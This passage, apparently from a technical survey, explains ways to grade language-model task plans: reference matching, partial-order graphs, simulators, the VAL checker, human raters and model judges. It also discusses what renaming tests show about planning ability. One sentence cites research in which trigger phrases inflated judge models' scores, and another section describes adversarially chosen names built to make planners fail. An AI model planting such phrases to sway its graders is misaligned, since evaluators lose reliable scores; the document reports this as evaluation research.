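The smallest change is to store several correct plans for each task and compare the model's plan with the closest one. People can write the extra plans, or a planning program can generate them. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* used a program to produce the five lowest-cost plans for each problem. The grader then chose the one that shared the most steps with the model's plan in the same order, with a small penalty for a difference in length.

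If the office task had both the six-step plan and plan A as references, plan A would score 1 on exact match. Plan B would still get an LCS score of 0.83, because it is one step short of the six-step plan. Extra references can therefore raise the scores of working plans, but they don't lower the scores of failing ones.

The shortest plans may be nearly identical. In one block-stacking problem from the same study, the best plan is to pick up block b and stack it on block c. The chosen reference does the same after lifting c off another block and putting it straight back. Similarly, the shortest working plan for the office task has six steps, and the seven-step plans include plan A but also many copies of the reference with a pointless trip to the chair. A program that returned only five plans could easily leave out plan A. This may partly explain why the study's results were much the same with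 only the best plan as the reference.

### A partial-order reference

A partial-order reference lists the required steps and which of them must come before others. Any order that follows those rules is correct. If a shopper has to pick up five products and the order doesn't matter, one partial-order reference replaces 120 separate sequences.

The office task has four required steps: PickupObject Report, OpenObject Drawer, PutObject Drawer and CloseObject Drawer. The agent must pick up the report and open the drawer before PutObject, and PutObject must come before CloseObject. The agent must also be in the right place for each step, but navigation isn't itself a required step, so the number of trips doesn't matter.

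| Check | Reference | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is at the printer for PickupObject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent is at the drawer for the other required steps | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the two it includes |
| PickupObject comes before PutObject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenObject comes before PutObject | Yes | Yes | No, it is missing |
| PutObject comes before CloseObject | Yes | Yes | Yes |
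| Result | Pass | Pass | Fail |

The reference and plan A now get the same result, and plan A's second trip to the drawer costs it nothing.

The person who writes the ordering rules can still make mistakes, either by adding an unnecessary rule that rejects working plans or by leaving out a necessary one, so that failing plans are accepted. For a one-armed robot that can't open a drawer while holding the report, OpenObject must also come before PickupObject. With that rule added, plan A passes and the original reference fails.

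Checking order alone also misses steps that undo earlier ones. Suppose a plan opens the drawer, closes it, tries to put the report in, and closes it again. The plan contains all four steps in a permitted order, but the report can't go in because the drawer is shut. The grader also needs a rule that nothing may close the drawer between OpenObject and PutObject.

### How RoboBench scores a plan

*Robobench* combines a partial-order reference with a language model that simulates the plan. Its planning tasks come mainly from videos of real robots. The planner gets an instruction and the first frame of the video, and writes the full sequence of actions. The reference is a hand-annotated directed graph. Each node is a step, which consists of a skill, an object and sometimes a parameter such as a direction. An arrow from one node to another means the first step must come before the second.

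A judge model receives the image, the reference steps, the graph and the planner's answer. It gives two scores from 0 to 10. For *node correctness*, it matches each step in the plan to at most one reference step. The skill, object and parameter must all agree, although the judge accepts another name for the same object. If m of the N reference steps have a match, then

node correctness = ⌊10m / N⌋,

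where the brackets mean rounding down.

For *task completion*, the judge works out the starting state from the image and lists the changes that the task requires, such as a drawer becoming open. It uses the graph to decide which changes depend on others. Then it goes through the plan one step at a time, checks whether each step is possible, and updates the state. A change counts only if it lasts until the last step that needs it, so closing the drawer too early doesn't go unnoticed. If the plan achieves a of the S required changes, then

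task completion = ⌊10a / S⌋,

and the final score is

(node correctness + task completion) / 20.

In the office task, the required changes would be that the drawer opens, the report ends up inside, and the drawer closes. Plan A has all six reference steps and achieves all three changes, so it scores (10 + 10)/20 = 1. Plan B has five of the six steps, which gives it 8 for node correctness. It achieves none of the changes, because closing the drawer counts only after the report is inside, so it scores (8 + 0)/20 = 0.4. The judge may assume small motions, such as moving to an object before picking it up, but the scoring rules don't let it assume that the drawer was opened.

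A plan that works by a different method from the reference loses marks. In an example from the judge's instructions, the reference uses a spoon to scoop and pour sauce, but the plan pours it straight from the jar. The sauce reaches the bowl, so task completion is 10, but no steps match, so node correctness is 0. The final score is 0.5, only slightly more than plan B's. Task completion is more useful for judging whether a plan works, and a test should report it separately.

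The combined method's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with human judgements, compared with 0.73 for a simpler method that asked a model to rate qualities such as rationality. A high correlation means the two sets of scores tend to rise together, but it doesn't show how often the judge passes a plan that would fail.

Judge models also agreed less about the simulation than about matching steps. When four models scored the same 200 tasks, their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.948 for node correctness and 0.854 for completion. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency, was 0.790 for node correctness and 0.585 for completion. A prompt with scoring rules but no step-by-step simulation produced slightly higher agreement on completion, at 0.900. Simulation may still be more accurate, but it gives judges more chances to disagree.

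The final score seems to measure something besides good planning. People averaged 54.50 out of 100 on the main planning tasks, while GPT-5.4 averaged 70.91 with the image and 73.74 without it. People are probably no worse than the model at planning a task like putting things in drawers. The model more likely scored higher because node correctness depends on matching the reference's choice of skills and notation, which a model can often guess from the instruction.

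Errors in the reference also affect the score. When the researchers corrupted 10 per cent of the reference steps in 30 tasks, three models lost between 1.1 and 8.6 points, though their ranking stayed the same. When they instead deleted 5 per cent of the steps, GPT-5's score rose from 66.6 to 75.0, putting it ahead of Claude, because there were fewer steps to complete.

### Running the plan and testing the result

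A simulator can carry out the plan, and a program can then check the resulting scene. *LoTa-Bench* does this by checking only the final state. That is enough for the office task, where the report must end up in a closed drawer, but not for tasks where the order matters to the user or an object has to be somewhere temporarily.

Chang, Chhablani and colleagues (2025), in *PARTNR*, handle these cases by testing every state from the start of the task to the end. PARTNR has 100,000 household tasks for a robot and a person working together. Each task has its own evaluation function, a short program written by a language model. One instruction is to put the toys in the toy box and after that to set the plants on the shelf next to each other. Its function has three parts:

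- *Propositions* are the conditions to meet. Each toy must be in the box, each plant must be on a shelf, and the plants must be next to each other. The room has two shelves, so the function lists both as alternatives.
- *Dependencies* determine when to test a condition. The function tests whether the plants are next to each other only while they are on a shelf.
- *Constraints* limit how the agents may meet the conditions. Here, the toys must be in the box before the plants are on the shelf, and everything must still be in place at the end.

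Other constraints link the choices in different parts of a task. If the instruction is to fill one of the cups and then put that cup on the table, any cup will do, but it must be the same one both times. A function can require a certain number of objects, such as any two spoons. The score is the share of propositions that the agents satisfied under these rules, and the task is a success only if they satisfied every proposition.

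This format suits shopping because it requires the test's author to decide what counts as a correct purchase. For "Buy a carton of milk", the author can list every carton of dairy milk as an alternative and either include the oat milk or leave it out. But a function can test only the conditions in its vocabulary. PARTNR has conditions for whether an object is clean, filled or switched on, but none for whether a drawer is open, so an office plan that left the drawer open would pass.

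The language model also makes mistakes when it writes the functions. Manual inspection found that 50 per cent were correct at first, and 92 per cent were correct when the prompt included a verified function for a similar task. Common errors were the wrong order and the wrong type of condition. In one example, the instruction is to move a cable to the bedroom, but the function requires it to be on the bed. Like a single reference, this function rejects a valid outcome, such as the cable being on the bedroom desk.

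About 10 per cent of the generated instructions were also faulty, so only 83 per cent of tasks were correct in both respects. Human correction and filtering raised this to 98 per cent. People took about 30 seconds to check each task and about two minutes to attempt it in the simulator.

### Checking preconditions with VAL

A grader with formal rules for the actions can test a plan without a full simulator. The standard program for this is VAL, which checks plans written in the planning notation PDDL. It was first built for an international planning competition (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004).

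*Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025) explains that VAL needs three inputs: a domain file with the rules for every action, a problem file with the starting state and the goal, and the plan. VAL checks the first action's preconditions, applies its effects, and moves on to the next action. If every action can run, it checks whether the final state meets the goal. For an invalid plan, VAL can also identify the first action whose preconditions fail, and *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) uses this information as feedback.

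With rules like those in the office table, VAL would accept the reference and plan A, but it would stop plan B at PutObject because the drawer is shut. VAL doesn't need a reference plan, and *ProtoReasoning* (2025) accepts any plan that passes. If efficiency matters, a planning program can find the shortest plan for comparison. Plan A would then be valid but not optimal.

VAL's verdict is normally only as reliable as the rules it receives. Having a language model write the rules saves time, but the resulting file can load without errors and still describe the wrong task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that model-written PDDL on one benchmark usually had valid syntax, but only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of it had the right meaning.

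Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) warn that VAL may not match the intended meaning of PDDL exactly because its code is so heavily optimised for speed. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) couldn't use VAL because VAL lacked some PDDL features that the study's problems required. Neither problem is likely to matter for eight simple office actions, for which a short custom program is enough. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses such a program to parse the actions, check their preconditions and test the goal.

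Converting the model's text into formal actions can introduce errors before the check begins. When a step has the wrong format, the checker in *LexiCon* (2025) replaces it with the allowed action with the most similar spelling. In the office task, this method would change "ShutObject Drawer" to "PutObject Drawer" rather than "CloseObject Drawer", because "PutObject" is only two letter edits away. A short list of accepted synonyms would be safer.

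A precondition checker can also give partial credit. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* measures the share of a plan that runs before the first violation, which is 3/5 = 0.6 for plan B. This score shouldn't replace the goal test, because a plan can run to the end without reaching the goal. On problems about scheduling satellite observations, 97 per cent of GPT-6 Sol's plans and 74 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's could run to the end, but only 39 per cent of each model's plans reached the goal.

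### Human rating

People can judge plans that no one anticipated, and they don't need formal rules. Their main weakness is that they mentally fill in missing steps, as some of Huang and colleagues' raters seem to have done.

Better instructions can reduce this. The raters for *Robobench* had a background in robotics and trained on a shared set of criteria. They judged whether the plan could run in the scene shown and whether it would complete the task, and a second person checked each judgement. Afterwards, disagreement on a validation sample was below 4 per cent. Asking these two questions separately, as the SayPlan study also did, makes it harder for a rater to pass plan B.

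How the material is presented also affects raters' accuracy. Chang and colleagues compared a plain-text version of PARTNR's tasks and evaluation functions with a diagram of the rooms, objects and required movements. In a small study with 22 participants, people checked the diagrams 2.6 times as fast as the text and were 8 per cent more accurate. A grading tool for office plans could similarly show the drawer's state and what the robot is holding after each step.

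### Language models as judges

A language model can check thousands of plans without formal rules, but it can miss errors and flag good steps as errors. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) measured how often each happens. The study used 100 recordings from TEACh, a collection of household tasks people carried out in a simulator. Annotators marked the errors in 1,408 actions, and four models then tried to find them.

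The judge model checked the action sequence for needless actions, actions that contradicted earlier ones or the goal, and missing actions. Examples include picking up a remote control while cooking, and slicing bread for a sandwich but never assembling the sandwich. The judge commented on every line, marked actions to remove, and described any that were missing. A planner model then revised the sequence, and the judge checked it again. This repeated until the judge found no more problems or five rounds had passed.

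*Recall* is the share of the marked errors that the judge found, and *precision* is the share of the judge's objections that were right. The table gives both for a single pass, and for the loop when the same model was both judge and planner.

| Judge | Single pass: recall | Single pass: precision | Loop: recall | Loop: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o4-mini | 80% | 93% | 88% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 100% | 68% | 100% |
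| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 90% | 89% | 99% |
| LLaMA 4 Scout | 74% | 85% | 75% | 89% |
| Rule-based program | 22% | 71% | – | – |

The highest recall was 90 per cent, with o4-mini as judge and DeepSeek-R1 as planner, but precision for that pairing fell to 80 per cent. The loop improved Gemini's results a lot but did not improve DeepSeek's. By the third round, 96.5 per cent of the sequences had stopped changing because the judge found no more errors in them, though they could still contain errors it missed.

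These results are encouraging for cleaning up recorded demonstrations, the study's purpose. They are weaker evidence about grading plans, because people rather than language models produced the sequences, and because the scores combine needless steps with missing ones. A judge could have good recall by finding every needless step with a remote control while overlooking drawers that were never opened, and missing steps like these matter more to whether a plan works. The rule-based program's low recall also doesn't count against VAL, which tests whether steps can run and so accepts a harmless extra one.

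The judges sometimes wrongly flagged necessary preparation or a second use of the same type of object. In one task, the judge's feedback was to remove the step that picked up a second plate for the table. These false alarms are a particular concern for plan A, which opens the drawer well before it has anything to put inside and then goes back to it. A judge might wrongly flag the first trip.

Hariharan and colleagues also cite research in which short trigger phrases raised the scores that judge models gave. A grader can reduce this risk by giving the judge only the parsed steps, without the planner's explanations.

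### A grading procedure without a simulator

A precondition checker is the best main grader for a new set of office or shopping plans because the set of actions is small, the checker gives the same answer every time, and its rules fit in a table or a short program. People can use the other methods to find its mistakes.

1. **Write the action rules.** Give each action its preconditions and effects. State how many objects the agent can hold and whether it can open a drawer with its hand full. Put the same rules in the planner's prompt.
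2. **Write the start and the goal for each task.** Include the state and location of every relevant object. List the acceptable alternatives, such as which cartons count as milk, and any rule about payment or permission. If no action means "pay", state that placing the milk on the checkout completes the task.
3. **Fix the parsing rules before reading any answers.** Accept listed synonyms and ignore introductory lines, but don't delete or repair wrong steps. Count a plan that can't be parsed as a failure, and put questions and refusals in a separate group for people to judge.
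4. **Run each plan through the rules.** Check each step, update the state, and stop at the first step that can't run. If the plan reaches the end, test the goal. If full rules would take too long to write, use a partial-order reference with location conditions.
5. **Test the checker on plans with known results.** The office reference and plan A should pass if the agent can open a drawer while holding something. Plan B should fail, and so should the plan that puts the stapler in the drawer and the one that closes the drawer too early.
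6. **Have two people review a random sample of passes and failures.** If they find a working plan that failed, or the reverse, correct the rule and grade every plan again. Even if they find no mistakes in 50 plans, the true error rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.
7. **Use a judge model only where the rules have no answer,** such as for an unlisted object name. Measure its precision and recall against the human reviews first.
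8. **Report separate figures** for the share of plans that could be parsed, the share that could run, and the share that reached the goal. An LCS score can go beside them as a measure of similarity to the reference.

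## What do the results show about planning ability?

A checker can show that a plan works, but not how the model produced it. One model might write the six office steps because it has read many descriptions of people putting papers away, while another might work out what each action does to the printer tray and the drawer. Both plans would pass, but the first model would do much worse on a task with no familiar routine.

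### What a short task can test

At least four abilities can contribute to a plan. *Recall* supplies a familiar routine, such as fetching something, opening a drawer, putting it in and closing the drawer. *Adaptation* fits the routine to the listed objects, for example by leaving out "OpenObject Drawer" when the drawer is already open. *State tracking* records what each action changes, for example that the hand is full and the drawer is open at step five. *Search* compares alternative sequences and drops those that don't reach the goal.

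The office task mostly tests recall. The instruction names the report, the printer and the drawer, so a model could write the reference plan without reading the object list if it guessed that the drawer was shut. A second version with the drawer already open would test adaptation, because a model that relied on the routine would still include a step to open it. The task needs little tracking, since the six steps change only the agent's location, what it holds, the report's location and whether the drawer is open. It needs almost no search because no sensible-looking step leaves the agent stuck.

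A shopping task can require more search if its conditions affect one another. There are 495 ways to choose four of twelve products for a lunch, and if the lunch has a budget, an expensive first choice may rule out most of them.

In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) divide planning into two parts: knowing what actions exist and what they do, and arranging them so that none interferes with another. They argue that language models' broad knowledge gives them an advantage in the first part. In their view, most tasks where models appear to plan, such as weddings and recipes, involve little of the second part or are judged by very forgiving standards. The office task is closer to a recipe than to problems where actions can interfere with one another.

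### Planning without seeing the room

Jansen's GPT-2 got 22 to 26 per cent of ALFRED plans fully right from the instruction alone, with no images or object list. It was trained on 7,793 instructions and tested on 7,571 others.

Many of the mismatches came from the first step, which usually sends the agent to the first object's location, because the instruction often doesn't mention that location. When Jansen took the first step as given, the share of matching plans rose to 53 per cent with strict matching and 58 per cent with permissive matching. He then examined 100 plans that were still wrong and found that GPT-2 had named the wrong location in 45 and the wrong object in only 4.

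GPT-2 could therefore produce more than half of the plans from the instruction, the starting place and what it had learned in training. Some of what it learned was specific to ALFRED. For example, it often put used cutlery in the fridge or microwave, as the training plans frequently do. When Jansen cut the training data to 1 per cent, which left about four demonstrations of each task type, the score fell from 58 per cent to 8 per cent. Most of the score thus depended on training with ALFRED plans, although GPT-2 may also have needed more examples to learn the format.

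*Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) argues that this kind of training turns planning into approximate retrieval from memory. Jansen's results fit that description, but the plans can still be useful. A robot that follows the usual routine will be right whenever the room has the usual arrangement, and Jansen suggests using such a plan as a first guess to revise once the robot can see the room.

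The result means that a high test score may be weak evidence that the model used the scene. Test makers can check this by deleting the object list and running the same tasks again. If a model matches 60 per cent of reference plans with the list and 55 per cent without it, the list accounts for only five percentage points. A better check uses pairs of tasks with the same instruction but different scenes, as in AsgardBench, where the right steps depend on whether a mug is clean.

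### PlanBench and the renaming test

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) designed *PlanBench* to separate planning from this kind of recall. They took problems from planning competitions, and a program can generate new ones and check every answer. Most of their results come from Blocksworld, in which a hand must rearrange blocks into given stacks. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Five blocks can be arranged in 501 ways, not counting arrangements with a block in the hand.

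The PlanBench prompt gives the preconditions and effects of every action, so the model doesn't have to infer them as it does in the office task. It then gives a solved example and a new problem. Any plan that reaches the goal passes. In one case, GPT-4 moved a block unnecessarily and wrote six steps where the stored plan has four. PlanBench counted this as a success, while the LCS score would have been 4/6 = 0.67.

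PlanBench also tests state tracking by giving the model a starting arrangement of blocks and a list of actions, from which it must describe the result. GPT-4 got 31.8 per cent of these descriptions right, slightly less than the 34.3 per cent it scored on writing plans. Describing every block is demanding, but the score makes it doubtful that GPT-4 reliably tracked the blocks when it planned.

The renaming test keeps each problem the same but changes the words. In one version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "the hand is empty" becomes "harmony". The prompt still explains what must be true before an attack and what changes afterwards. Another version uses random strings. In the office task, an equivalent rule might be that "Feast Drawer" requires "Harmony Drawer", with no hint that the first means putting something in the drawer and the second means that the drawer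 is open.

Renaming made a large difference to GPT-4, though it makes none to a *symbolic planner*, a program that searches for a plan using formal rules. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) later reported results on the same test for o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The table shows the share of 600 problems solved.

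| Planner | Familiar names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023, one example) | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| o1-preview (2024, no example) | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |
| Fast Downward (symbolic planner) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's correct plans probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning from the stated rules should still work when the names are changed. These scores are now out of date, but the argument still applies to any model whose score falls after renaming.

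### What a drop in score means

People may also depend on familiar words. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compares people and models on the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to check a rule. Both do better when the rule describes a realistic situation than when it is abstract. In the 2023 Blocksworld study, 39 of 50 people wrote a valid plan, but they saw only the familiar names. Without a human score on the renamed problems, we can't tell how GPT-4's drop compares with people's.

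People could write a glossary of the new names and translate the problem back. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 such a glossary, but it still solved only about 10 per cent of the renamed problems, so the unfamiliar names were not its only difficulty.

Later reasoning models behave differently. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a small language model to invent names that make other models' plans fail. They used a symbolic solver to confirm that each renamed problem could still be solved. The table shows the share of valid plans for Blocksworld and for Unlock, in which an agent must pick up a key and open a locked door.

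| Task and model | Original names | Random English words | Names chosen to cause failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 56% | 33% |
| Blocksworld, o4-mini | 92% | 44% | 40% |
| Unlock, DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 73% | 14% |
| Unlock, o4-mini | 93% | 57% | 16% |

Unlock is about as simple as the office task, so confusing names can make a planner fail even when the plan is short. But when Obadinma and Zhu asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out what the strange names meant, it recovered most of them, including those that had made its plans fail. It also planned well once the problem used the recovered names. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore interpret the names and plan separately, but often failed when it had to do both at once. The last column is also a worst case, because its names were chosen to make the planner fail, unlike the odd product codes or internal abbreviations that office prompts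 will sometimes contain.

The effect can also be gradual. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* reports a test in which Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, was given the same 40 Blocksworld problems with more and more of the names replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5 per cent with no names replaced to 47.5 per cent with half replaced and 40.0 per cent with all replaced. Familiar names helped the model, but it solved many problems without them. The score after renaming therefore matters as much as the size of the drop, because a drop shows that a model uses the names but not that it relies on them alone.

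### Frontier models and symbolic planners

The best models now do well on the remaining score. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 45 new problems for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These problems are much harder than PlanBench's. Some Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks, and some problems take more than 1,000 steps to solve.

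Each model received the formal description of the problem, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but had no tools. The plan checker VAL tested the answers. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. The table shows how many of the 360 problems each model and planner solved, with random strings as the new names.

| Planner | Type | Original names | Renamed |
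|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Symbolic | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | Symbolic | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | Symbolic | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is small and depends on the choice of domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 problems in Childsnack and Scorpion Maidu solved 23, and without that domain Gemini 3.1 Pro would trail by 201 to 211. But language models can now solve formal planning problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer after renaming.

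Recognition does not seem to explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on the renamed problems. Its reasoning shows that it often identified four of the domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, but never identified the other four. It lost a net seven problems in each group, whereas it should have lost more in the unrecognised domains if recognition had kept its score up.

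These results are good evidence of state tracking. Some of the valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729. The models had no simulator for checking where the objects were, so one wrong assumption about the scene could have made such a plan fail.

The evidence that the models search through alternative plans is weaker. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method always works, so the model only has to know it and keep track of the blocks, not compare alternatives. Corrêa and colleagues found that language models did particularly well where plans repeat the same pattern. In Sokoban, where one bad push can trap a box for good, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. In Floortile, however, where robots can block their own way by painting the floor, Gemini 3.1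 Pro solved 25 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 21.

This comparison counted any valid plan, regardless of length. Symbolic planners keep a clear advantage when the task requires the shortest plan. They also need far less computing power, often solving a problem in seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run.

Newer models still have trouble with some unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra scored 81.87 per cent on the easy planning tasks in *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, while people scored 99.87 per cent. It averaged 49.80 per cent on planning tasks across all difficulty levels, and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 4.20 per cent. A high score on competition problems evidently doesn't guarantee a high score on every kind of planning.

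### How far model plans are from symbolic ones

*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, first released in 2025 and later updated with 2026 models, reports much less favourable results. On average, only the first 3.55 actions of a model's plan could run, while the shortest correct plans averaged 9.47 actions. Of the invalid plans, 58.3 per cent failed at the first action. The study finds no clear evidence that the models derived their plans logically or tracked the state.

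The averages combine eight very different models. Four are small open models, such as Qwen3 8B, and the others include GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, so the figure of 3.55 doesn't describe a frontier model or any other single model. The study also discarded 5,479 of 16,000 outputs because the model timed out, gave no answer or wrote something the parser couldn't read.

The form of the prompt also made a large difference. On problems about scheduling satellite observations, 57 per cent of plans were valid when the prompt used formal notation and included an example. When the prompt was in English and had no example, only 3 per cent were valid, although 51 per cent could run to the end. The model may have misread the goal in the plans that ran but missed it, but the study didn't test this separately. Corrêa and colleagues used formal notation throughout, which probably explains part of their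 better results.

Failure at the first action is also weak evidence about how well a model tracks changes in state. No action has yet changed the starting state described in the prompt, so the model has misread or ignored the prompt, or misunderstood the action. Later failures would show more clearly that the model had lost track of the state.

The study's repair test provides more evidence about recall. A program took each invalid plan, swapped object names consistently, rotated the order of the steps and kept the parts that matched a reference. If a model had copied a plan for a similar problem and failed to adapt it, these edits could make the plan valid. On two-step problems in two of the domains, they raised the success rate of models from 2025 by 27.6 per cent, but raised the newer models' rate by only 11.1 per cent. Newer models therefore seem less likely to fail by copying a nearly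 correct plan, though the test can't show how they produce their plans.

### Planner, source of candidates or translator

Researchers disagree about what part a language model should play in a planning system, and partly over what counts as being able to plan. Corrêa and colleagues measure how many problems a model solves, and they describe the question of whether models can plan as "settling". Valmeekam and colleagues also want a model to keep solving problems when the names in them change, and they want a guarantee that the answer is correct.

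The best evidence for using a model as the planner is Gemini 3.1 Pro's score against the competition winners. A model can also start from an ordinary request, without anyone writing formal rules first. But its plans aren't guaranteed to work, and it may write a plan when none exists. When Valmeekam and colleagues made 100 Blocksworld problems impossible, o1-preview recognised 27 of them and wrote a full plan for 54. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at recognising impossible problems. This ability matters in a shop, where the requested milk may be out of stock.

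*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposes that the model generate candidate plans. An external checker tests each candidate and returns the errors, and the system releases only plans that pass. In the 2023 study, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 up to 15 more attempts, with feedback from VAL, at 50 Blocksworld problems it had failed. GPT-4 solved 41 of them, compared with 5 of 50 when the problems used misleading names.

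Candidate plans can be useful even when they are wrong. LPG, a symbolic planner that repairs a draft plan, needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's Blocksworld plan, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty one. GPT-4's drafts gave no such benefit on renamed problems. Feedback from checking plans still helps newer models. When problems used names that Obadinma and Zhu's system had chosen to cause failure, feedback raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 33 to 76 per cent in Blocksworld, but only from 14 to 27 per cent in Unlock.

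People check plans less reliably than programs do. In another part of the 2023 study, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions did not plan significantly better or faster than people who worked alone, and 3 of 48 accepted an incorrect suggestion.

The third approach uses the *model as a translator*. The model turns the request into formal rules, a starting state and a goal, and a symbolic planner finds the plan. According to *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026), this is appealing because it separates understanding the language from solving the problem. In *PDDLCoder* (2026), a system that writes and revises the formal description using external tools produced executable plans for 89.6 per cent of problems. Models that planned directly reached at most 74.5 per cent, but earlier translation methods reached only 45.3 per cent. The advantage therefore depends on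 being able to test and revise the translation.

As with VAL, the guarantee holds only if the rules are right. If the model leaves out the rule that the drawer must be opened first, the symbolic planner can return plan B as a correct solution. This is a serious weakness for office tasks, where finding a sequence is easy and the most likely mistake is leaving out something obvious.

Translating only the goal is a smaller job, because people can write the action rules once and reuse them. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six current models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language, and reported significant progress, with occasional failures caused by ambiguous wording and by limits in what the formal description could express. Translating whole problems is also harder when they involve many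 objects. According to *TESS* (2026), most methods that combine language models with formal planning still struggle in such cases, which is a bigger obstacle in a shop with 250 products than at a desk with one drawer.
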